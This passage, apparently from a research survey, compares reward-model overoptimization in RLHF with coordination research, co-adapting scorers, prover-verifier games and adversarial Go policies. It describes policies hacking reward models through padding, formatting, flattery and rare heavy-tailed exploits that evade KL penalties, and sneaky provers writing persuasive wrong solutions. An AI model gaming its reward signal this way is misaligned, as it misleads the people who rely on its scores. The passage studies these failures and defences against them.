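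Exact checks also have limits. A check on the final answer doesn't establish that the explanation is clear or even valid. A check can also be so hard that every answer fails, which leaves the developer no way to separate better answers from worse ones. On a set of programming problems, the model that Afrin and Shihab tested passed none of the test suites, so every answer got the same mark. Most requests to a chatbot have no exact check, so the developer has to go back to comparing one learned judge with another. When Afrin and Shihab tried this with two held-out judges from different families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

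## Which other remedies from coordination research carry over?

Besides varying the training partners, coordination researchers have used other methods to keep an agent from depending on a particular teammate. They have relabelled partners' moves at random, kept agents close to human play, and prepared them for partners who behave worse than expected. Each method has a rough counterpart for reward models, though most of these pairings are inferred from how the methods work rather than made by the researchers who developed them.

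### Relabelling the partner

Other-play, the method that raised cross-play scores in Hanabi, relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ renames the states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the rules and rewards exactly as they were. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi is one example. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), whereas other-play maximises

E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

with a new φ drawn at random for each game. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay a full point. An agent that always picks one of them now finds its partner on the same lever only one time in nine. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so both players can settle on it and earn 0.9 every time.

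Hu and colleagues compare this with domain randomization, which varies irrelevant details during training so that an object detector, for instance, gives the same result whatever the camera angle. Extending the idea to reward models is a natural inference, since a reward model should give the same score to two answers that differ only in ways that don't matter.

The most literal translation would be to reword each answer at random before scoring it, so that the policy maximises E_g[r(x, g(y))], where g is a random rewording. If a reward model gives 3 undeserved points to any answer containing "moreover", and one rewording in ten keeps the word, the policy would gain only 0.3 points on average by using it. The methods below instead train the reward model to ignore such changes before policy training starts.

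### Training on paraphrases and borrowed answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reward models need this. They applied 28 changes to the paired answers in RewardBench, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting quotation marks around both. None of the changes should affect which answer is better, but all ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some did worse than chance on some changes. In the mathematics questions, every correct answer had its result in a box and every wrong answer had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

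They then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, by minimising

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the score in the training data and α = 10. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and then on the changed ones.

| Type of question | Standard reward model | Trained to match paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
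| Harder chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

Except on safety, the new reward model did worse on the original pairs and better on the changed ones. Other-play has a similar tradeoff in the lever game, where agents score a tenth of a point less with their training partner but do far better with new partners. The new reward model also did better on changes it hadn't trained on, such as extra instructions in the prompt. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the new one's choices, in up to 59% of comparisons.

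Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add two kinds of comparison to the training data using answers borrowed from other prompts, so they don't have to choose which changes to make. In the first kind, an answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one. In the second, two borrowed answers tie. Suppose the preferred answers in the original data often use bold text, so a reward model could do well just by favoring bold text. In the new comparisons, borrowed answers with bold text lose to relevant ones and tie with other borrowed answers, so bold text predicts the preferred answer much less reliably.

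Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to label pairs of answers and trained a policy on them. With the new reward model, the policy's answers were shorter (1,723 characters instead of 2,416) and beat GPT-4's 43.3% of the time instead of 41.1%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

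The ties are the part most like other-play, because they teach the reward model that two answers in different styles can be equally good. But they added little, since the adjusted win rate was still 51.7% without them. Most of the improvement came from the comparisons between relevant and borrowed answers.

In another test, Liu and colleagues planted a flaw by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. Their reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers with this opening. The method should work less well on sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer borrowed from another prompt can still be long or full of bold text, but it is unlikely to flatter this user's opinion.

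Unlike an ensemble, invariance training can remove a bias that every reward model shares, such as a preference for bold text. Its counterpart in coordination research, other-play, mostly deals with arbitrary choices that differ between runs, and shared biases hardly arise in that setting.

### Which changes shouldn't matter?

We can tell from a game's rules which relabellings are harmless, but text has no equivalent check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic paraphrases may not preserve meaning exactly, and even putting quotation marks around an answer arguably makes its style worse. They therefore mainly tested whether the ranking of two answers changed, not whether each score stayed the same.

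*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) contains the closest formal match to other-play. It describes changes in length or tone as a mathematical group, as are the colour swaps in Hanabi, and trains the reward model to be insensitive to them. The paper connects this approach to earlier work on image classifiers that rely on irrelevant backgrounds. With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training and 87.0% for the best competing method. On a second benchmark, its reward scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

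The group is an idealisation, though, because every operation in a group has an exact inverse, and padding out an answer that was cut to half its length doesn't restore the lost content. Ye and colleagues also had to choose which features to discourage. They counted characters and distinct words by rule, and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd choice, since a reward model is supposed to reward it.

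A wrong guess can badly hurt coordination. If the designers mistakenly treated all ten levers in the lever game as interchangeable, other-play would shuffle the 0.9 lever along with the rest. No choice would then earn more than 0.1 on average in training, and the agents could no longer coordinate using that lever's distinct payoff, which is the only clue strangers share.

Length is the obvious example for text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) argues that changing the length of a mathematics answer shouldn't change its score if the solution is equally good. That seems right for mathematics, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often prefer detailed answers for good reason and sometimes ask for them.

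Developers may already have overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words, wrong answers of about 184 words, and padded versions of the correct answers that averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded.

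Fein and colleagues' own remedy is to find the direction in the trained network's activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and subtract it before the network computes a score. The method reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It didn't work well against sycophancy or a preference for particular language models' styles, which apparently don't correspond to a single direction.

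Some researchers are trying to do without a list of irrelevant features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates some answers that differ in qualities that matter and others that differ only in ways that don't. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the relevant factors can be recovered from data without a measure of the irrelevant ones, given certain assumptions about how the data arose. But *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many existing methods still depend on fixed rules or features chosen beforehand.

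### Staying close to human play

An agent can also avoid private conventions by playing roughly as people do. Researchers first developed a method called piKL for games including Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. It rewards an agent for good play but charges it for departing from a policy learned from human games. In simplified form, with a partner μ, the agent maximises

J(π, μ) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_human)

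For a single decision, let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s. The best policy is then

π(a | s) ∝ π_human(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, with Q in place of the reward model's score and human play in place of the reference policy.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) adapts the idea to Hanabi, using the human policy to guide imitation, reinforcement learning and the search for moves during play. In two large experiments with people, this worked better than training an ordinary best response to an imitation of human players, which is roughly what Carroll and colleagues did in *Overcooked*. The method needs a lot of human data to learn the initial policy, so it would be harder to apply to less popular games.

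In coordination research, the KL penalty adds information about what a human partner will probably do, whereas in RLHF it mainly guards against errors in the reward model. Suppose people go clockwise round the Coordination Ring 90% of the time. If the agent's Q estimates are equal for both directions, the formula leaves the human proportions unchanged, so the agent also goes clockwise 90% of the time.

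If the evaluator were perfect, an RLHF policy would have no scoring errors to exploit, and the penalty for departing from its reference policy would only limit its score. Hanabi's scoring is already perfect, but staying close to human play still helps because the agent doesn't know which conventions its partner will follow. If it knew the partner's exact policy, it could drop the penalty and learn a best response.

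When people need to understand a model's output, a KL penalty can help keep it readable as well as keep its scores reliable. In the picture games with speakers and listeners, a KL penalty that kept captions close to ordinary English also made them easier for people to understand. A chatbot's reference policy also learned from human writing, so the penalty probably has both effects on its answers.

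### When a KL penalty isn't enough

A KL penalty limits how far the whole distribution of answers moves, but it doesn't directly limit how badly the reward model can misjudge a single answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Very large errors are rare in that case, but they can still be frequent enough for the penalty to fail.

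Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, but with probability 10/t gives an answer that the reward model overrates by t points or more. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence depends on how often the reference policy gave such answers. The next table compares a heavy tail, where the reference policy gave them with probability 1/t², with a light one, where the probability was e^(−t):

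| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no KL penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. Its average true reward barely changes because nearly all its answers are the same as before. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because exp(r/λ) has an infinite average under the reference policy, so the probabilities can't be normalized.

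Kwa and colleagues themselves provide much of the case against worrying about this. They examined the scores of two open reward models on random text, and of one of those models on 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million answers per prompt to reach the same divergence.

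The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty coefficient would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow. They worry more about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, where a policy may gain more from making rare exploits more extreme than from improving its usual answers. A light-tailed or bounded reward function would rule out the catastrophic case.

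Bounding the scores doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, however. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n sampling with proxy scores rescaled to lie evenly between 0 and 1. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, which can include the familiar rise and fall. They propose finding the peak and stopping there, which requires some examples with known true rewards.

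So heavy tails probably don't cause most of the overoptimization seen so far. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward indefinitely. The true reward didn't keep rising for the policies Gao and colleagues trained, most likely because the errors weren't independent of it. For example, padding an answer can increase the reward model's error while making the answer worse.

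Human-regularized play in Hanabi doesn't face this problem, because the rules of the game determine the score.

### Preparing for a partner's worst behaviour

Strategic risk aversion protects an agent against changes in its partner's behaviour. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, do this by imagining an adversary who can alter the partner's policy μ but pays for each departure from it. If the agent takes action a and u(a, b) is its payoff when the partner takes action b, the agent values a at

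min over p of { E_{b∼p}[u(a, b)] + (1/τ) · KL(p ‖ μ) }

Here p is the altered policy, and a larger τ makes the agent more cautious by reducing the penalty on the adversary's changes. The KL term here limits the imagined partner's deviation rather than the agent's.

Qu and colleagues are particularly concerned with free-riding, where one agent leaves most of the work to the other. In their games, both players receive a shared reward, minus a penalty for their own effort. A free-rider does badly if its partner stops working, so an agent that prepares for this has a reason to contribute. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, enough risk aversion rules out equilibria in which the players' penalties differ by more than a chosen amount, however small.

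One of their examples has two robots pushing an object. Suppose reaching the target takes 30 units of force, and each robot loses half the square of the shortfall and half the square of its own effort. At the ordinary equilibrium each pushes with 10 units, and each loses 50 for the shortfall and 50 for effort. More cautious robots push harder, in case the other doesn't. At 12 units each, the total loss falls from 100 to 90, though at 14 units it is back to 100. (These figures leave out a constant loss from random variation in the robots' moves.)

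In experiments, agents trained this way worked more reliably with new partners than agents trained with a standard method, which often learned to free-ride. A small preliminary test with teams of language models gave similar results.

Qu and colleagues contrast this improvement with single-agent learning, where robustness normally reduces performance. By that reasoning, the improvement shouldn't carry over to RLHF, because the policy already writes the whole answer and caution can't make it contribute more. Pessimism about reward-model scores can still raise the true reward, as it did with ensembles, but only by discounting errors in those scores.

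The mathematics does carry over. A standard identity turns the minimum above into

−(1/τ) · log E_{b∼μ}[exp(−τ · u(a, b))]

Replacing the partner's possible moves with k equally likely reward models gives a way to combine their scores:

−(1/τ) · log[(1/k) Σⱼ exp(−τ · rⱼ(x, y))]

When τ is small, this is close to the mean minus τ/2 times the variance. As τ grows, it approaches the lowest score, so the formula connects the variance penalty with the worst-case rule. In the earlier example, one answer had scores of 6, 1 and 2, and the other had 3, 2 and 2.5. The first answer ranks higher at τ = 0.1 (2.78 against 2.49), but the second ranks higher at τ = 1 (2.42 against 1.78). This use of the formula is an inference from the shared mathematics, and Qu and colleagues did not test it.

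Like the other ensemble rules, adversarial weighting can't correct an error that all the reward models share, because the adversary can only change how much weight each model gets. With a single frozen reward model, there is nothing to reweight, so the formula returns the original score.

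## When does the scorer become a partner that adapts?

The remedies discussed so far keep the scorer frozen while the policy trains. If developers instead keep updating the scorer, training can change how it scores outputs, using a loss to compare the alternatives. Whether the scorer and the policy can then develop a private convention depends on what that loss rewards.

Developers can refit the reward model to new human judgements of the policy's latest answers. They can train a scorer to tell right answers from wrong ones while training the policy to produce answers that the scorer rates as right. Or they can have the policy score its own answers.

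The source of the labels strongly affects whether refitting a reward model corrects its biases. Suppose people are indifferent between bulleted and plain answers, but a reward model scores bulleted ones 0.1 higher, so the policy starts to use bullets more often. If people label new pairs of bulleted and plain answers, they choose each style half the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is zero, so refitting on these labels removes the bias.

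If the labels come from the reward model's own scores, the bulleted answer wins every pair. The loss, −log σ(gap), falls from 0.64 at a gap of 0.1 to 0.13 at a gap of 2, so refitting widens the gap. A run that started with plain answers 0.1 ahead would end up favouring plain answers just as strongly. The policy and scorer would have converged by chance on one of two equally good styles, much as self-play agents converge on a lever.

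### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the synthetic experiment of Gao and colleagues to four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy, always from the same starting checkpoint, and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy with a very weak KL penalty.

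In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even past that point. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest labels worked less well, but still much better than the first round, which used just as many labels. More data therefore can't fully explain the improvement, and labels for the kind of answer the policy now writes also help.

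The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts roughly this shape, with the benefit of using k reward models proportional to log k, which is 0.69 for two models, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four. But the formula assumes one policy that keeps training, and the best version here reset the policy to its starting point each round, so this result doesn't test the formula.

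Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer distinct answers to compare. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the runs that had gone badly wrong, so a better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from a worse one.

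Wolf and colleagues also kept the old reward models and combined them with the new one. With the small proxies, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and worst-case rules came close to pooling the labels.

### Who sets the target?

A refitted reward model responds to the policy, because the policy writes the answers that people label. But people decide which answer wins. If the policy pads its answers and people dislike the padding, the new labels will lower the score for padding. The reward model is trained to predict people's choices, not to give the policy high scores.

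The policy and the reward model could still reach an equilibrium, where the policy can't raise its score and the reward model can't better predict people's choices between the policy's answers. But the reward model would have settled there because of what people chose, whereas in the lever game each player picks a lever only because the other does.

A reward model refitted to people's labels also learns their mistakes. If the users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up for flattery had labelled another batch of its answers, a reward model refitted to those labels would probably have given flattery higher scores.

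### Alignment collapse

Refitting the scorer can also fail without any agreement between it and the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, which skews the data for the next refit.

They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads with parameters θ, and the reward model follows with parameters φ. If S is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and L is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers, the leader's problem is

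max over θ of S(θ, φ\*(θ)), where φ\*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ)

A change in θ affects S in two ways. It changes the answers that the current reward model scores, and it changes the reward model that comes out of the next refit. Ordinary RLHF treats the reward model as fixed, so it ignores the second effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy that took both into account would in effect be maximising

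r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters if answer y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g measures how such shifts change the policy's average score. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large network. Their simplified version considers only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. With squared error as the loss and r\* as the true reward, the correction is

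−(r(x, y) − r\*(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

The last factor measures how sensitive the score is to a training step on that answer. Suppose it equals 0.5 for two answers, and the correction has a weight of 1. One answer scores 5 but is worth 2, so its corrected score is 3.5. The other scores 4 and is worth 4, so its score stays at 4 and is now the higher of the two. A policy with foresight avoids the overrated answer because training on the next set of labels will lower its score.

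A policy that anticipates the refit can still game the reward model. Under the exact formula, it maximises the reward model's score after the refit instead of before it. It could gain by writing an excellent answer that the reward model underrates and that shares some feature with its sloppy answers, so that the refit raises all their scores. The simplified correction ignores effects on other answers, so it removes this incentive and may be safer than the exact formula it approximates.

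Correct labels can make a reward model's errors worse, apparently mainly because the model lacks capacity. In a toy problem with a known true reward, Gauthier and colleagues refitted a small network to a rolling set of 50 samples. The ordinary policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger network made ordinary training work considerably better.

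They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen language model supplied the preference labels. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

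| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from past refits, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Labeller's preferences, against past refits | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row overstates the benefit of foresight, because that policy consulted the labeller when choosing its answers and the ordinary one couldn't. That extra information should help with or without a theory of steering. The second row is the fairer comparison. Its policy uses the change in the reward model's scores between the last two checkpoints, assuming that a falling score suggests the answer was overrated. Its lead is small, with a win rate of 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided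 test would give about 0.057.

The experiments kept different things between rounds, which may help explain why these results differ from the improvement Wolf and colleagues found over four rounds. Their most successful runs kept all the old labels and restarted the policy, while the toy experiment discarded old samples and continued with the same policy. Neither experiment produced anything like a private code, because the labels never rewarded the reward model for being wrong.

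### Making old labels go further

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the labels it already had. They give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. People's choices stay the same, so the reward model still learns from them. But reweighting can't add judgements about kinds of answer that nobody labelled.

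After ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that scored higher than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time under a gold reward model. After three stages of training with reweighted labels, the figure was 73.6%. The reweighting method also did better than ordinary training with larger policies and on chatbot prompts.

Much of the gain probably came from moving the reference point for the KL penalty, not from refitting. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues reset that point to the latest policy, which let the policy move further from where it started. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the reference point alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore needed no refitting. The weights were also nearly uniform in practice, because the researchers raised them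 to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair 1,000 times as likely under the new policy counted less than 1% more.

### A verifier with an opponent

A scorer can also learn from known answers instead of preferences. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a small verifier to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

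The helpful prover and the verifier have a common interest, because both do well when the verifier accepts a correct solution. They could therefore develop a convention: if the helpful prover ended every correct solution with "as required", the verifier could learn to accept solutions that end with that phrase without checking the arithmetic.

The sneaky prover makes that code hard to sustain, because it would soon end its wrong solutions with "as required" too, and the phrase would no longer predict correctness. A useful signal has to be hard to copy in a wrong solution, such as a clearly laid-out calculation. With only a helpful prover, the known answers would keep the verifier accurate but wouldn't stop it from relying on the phrase.

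Kirchner and colleagues also used people as held-out evaluators. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which a private code between the prover and verifier couldn't explain. They also became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training produced more persuasive mistakes. Like other exact checks, the method works only for problems with known answers.

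### When the policy is its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one language model write several answers to a prompt and grade them according to written instructions. They then trained it on preferences based on those grades. After each round, the updated model wrote and graded the next set of answers.

A private convention could arise here. Human-written examples shape the model at the start, but no new human judgement comes in afterwards, and any preference the model acquires as a writer may carry over to its grading. This could happen without intent. The example with bulleted answers shows how an arbitrary preference can grow when a scorer is trained on its own verdicts.

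In the original experiment, the model's answers improved over three rounds according to outside judges, and its grading came to agree better with people's rankings. Its answers also became much longer. The experiment gave no sign that the model had drifted away from people's standards altogether, though a shared bias would also produce longer answers.

Later results with machine-made labels are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues tested a rival method that uses such labels to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. In three of four settings, it did worse than leaving the reward model frozen. With the 1-billion-parameter summariser, for example, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training with a frozen reward model, and varied far more between runs.

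*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* goes further by updating the reward model at every training step. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the policy's network as it processes an answer. For each prompt, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. The updates take little compute because they change only the final scoring layer and the part that processes hidden states.

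The next table compares R2M with a frozen reward model and with a simpler method that retrains only the scoring layer on the reward model's outputs. The chat results are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Summaries, win rate | Chat, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.3% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own verdicts | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 81.6% | 34.5% |

Retraining the scorer on its own verdicts alone improved chat results but worsened summaries. The self-made labels may not be to blame, because further training on a fixed set of preference labels before policy training began also worsened summaries. R2M improved both. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, R2M's win rate on chat dropped to 25.4%, so the hidden states evidently contained useful information.

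The accuracy of R2M's reward model on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. This is good evidence that the reward model and the policy didn't drift entirely into agreeing only with each other. It is weaker evidence about the unusual answers a policy may write late in training, because the test pairs came from a standard dataset.

The paper defends the term that widens the gaps by showing that random scoring errors cancel on average when two answers are equally good. This assumes that the errors favour each answer equally often. A steady 0.1-point preference for bullets always favours bulleted answers, so it wouldn't cancel. Cross-play would be an informative test. If an updated reward model scored another run's policy much less accurately than its own, the reward model and its own policy would have come to depend on each other.

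### What real co-adaptation looks like

Researchers who study emergent communication train a speaker and a listener together. The pair starts with no language and has to invent a code, and the listener, unlike a frozen one, learns from the speaker's messages. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) work out what each side contributes to the learning problem.

The speaker sees an object x and sends a message m, and the listener assigns a probability ρ(x | m) to each object it might be. Both try to minimise the average of −log ρ(x | m). Let ρ\* be the best possible listener for the speaker's current code. Adding and subtracting log ρ\* splits the loss into two parts:

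loss = H(X | M) + E[KL(ρ\*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))]

The first part, the information loss, is the uncertainty that remains even for the best listener. It is zero if every message refers to only one object. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual listener is from the best one.

Suppose the speaker uses "ba" equally often for a red circle and a blue square. The best listener gives each a probability of one half, so the information loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the actual listener gives the red circle 0.8 and the blue square 0.2, the co-adaptation loss adds 0.22. The speaker can reduce the information loss by using separate words. The listener can reduce the co-adaptation loss by learning the code, or the speaker can reduce it by changing the code to suit the listener.

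In RLHF, the reward model is fitted to people's choices, and padding an answer doesn't become good because the policy does it. The communication game is different because the speaker's code determines the right interpretation of a message.

Rita and colleagues trained the speaker and listener on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes. The information loss soon fell almost to zero on both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker's messages distinguished the new objects well enough, but its listener couldn't interpret them.

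This is overfitting to a set of objects, since the listener was the same throughout, so it is a different problem from the SAD agents' trouble with new partners. But the two are connected, because the researchers also tested how well a newly trained listener could use each code to reconstruct unseen objects. The ordinary method scored 0.58 on this test.

Removing the part of its loss that overfits lowered the speaker's performance by about 15 percentage points. A speaker that has to suit a learning listener develops a more regular code, provided the listener hasn't memorised the training objects. Restarting the listener after every speaker update and stopping its training before it overfitted raised the score to 0.95. Standard ways of limiting overfitting in the listener raised it to at most 0.87, and applying them to the speaker brought no similar improvement.

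### Replacing the listener

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, replaced the listener less often. Their speaker used two-letter messages to describe 32 objects, which combined eight colours and four shapes. An untrained listener replaced the current one every 6,000 training steps, for a total of 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. A control speaker kept the same listener throughout.

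Both speakers ended with a success rate of about 97%, but new listeners learned the first speaker's language faster. That language was also more systematic. In one of the best examples, "bg" meant a black square, "hg" a blue square and "bd" a black star. The researchers measured how systematic each language was by correlating the similarity of objects with the similarity of their messages. A perfectly regular language has a correlation of 1. The correlation rose to 0.59 with listener replacement and fell to 0.51 without it.

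When ten listeners were replaced one at a time, most of the benefit disappeared, and the correlation was about 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. Li and Bowling explain that replacing every listener drops success to 20%, the rate for guessing among five objects, and a bonus for varied messages then pushes the speaker to experiment. When only one listener in ten is new, success drops only to about 82%, and there is little pressure on the speaker to change. With a bonus half as large, replacement had no visible effect.

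### Would replacing reward models do the same?

A reward model that learns from people probably doesn't become a partner that adapts to the policy. A new listener has to learn the speaker's code, so the speaker gains by making the code easy to learn. But a new reward model has already been trained on preference labels before it scores the policy's answers, so the policy can't teach it to reward padding.

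Replacing the reward model would mainly exchange one set of arbitrary errors for another. If the first model overrates "indeed" and the next overrates "moreover", a policy trained against each in turn may just switch words. An ensemble of the two would reduce both errors.

Replacing the reward model would also be a milder shock. Two reward models trained on similar labels give most ordinary answers similar scores, so the policy's score is unlikely to fall as far as a speaker's success does with an untrained listener. The policies that Wolf and colleagues carried over from round to round had also lost much of their variety, so they explored poorly. Restarting the policy along with the reward model worked better in that study, whereas Li and Bowling's speaker improved without being restarted.

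The listener experiments are more relevant when a scorer learns from its own judgments or the policy's. A replacement scorer trained on independent human labels could reveal an arbitrary preference that the old scorer and policy had developed, but one trained on the old scorer's judgments would learn that preference too, just as each new listener learns the speaker's existing code.

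## Is a frozen opponent or a noisy measurement a better comparison?

Overoptimization also resembles two failures other than overfitting to a partner. An agent can learn to beat one fixed opponent without learning to play well, and when someone picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. The three comparisons lead to different predictions about what happens when the evaluator changes or training continues.

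### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program uses both to search ahead. Researchers measure search in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

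Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It was learning a best response to a fixed policy, as an agent trained with a frozen partner does, except that KataGo lost whenever the adversary won.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
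|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

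The adversary won by getting KataGo to connect a large group of its stones in a ring, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its error was even clearer against an earlier adversary, which won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. After its last move in those games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were very unlike the ones KataGo had learned from, which is also the usual explanation for a reward model's errors far from its training data.

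The researchers also tried the ring-making adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while still planning its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. A Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others used the same idea against several more programs. The programs evidently shared the weakness, although an adversary fitted to one could only occasionally exploit it in another.

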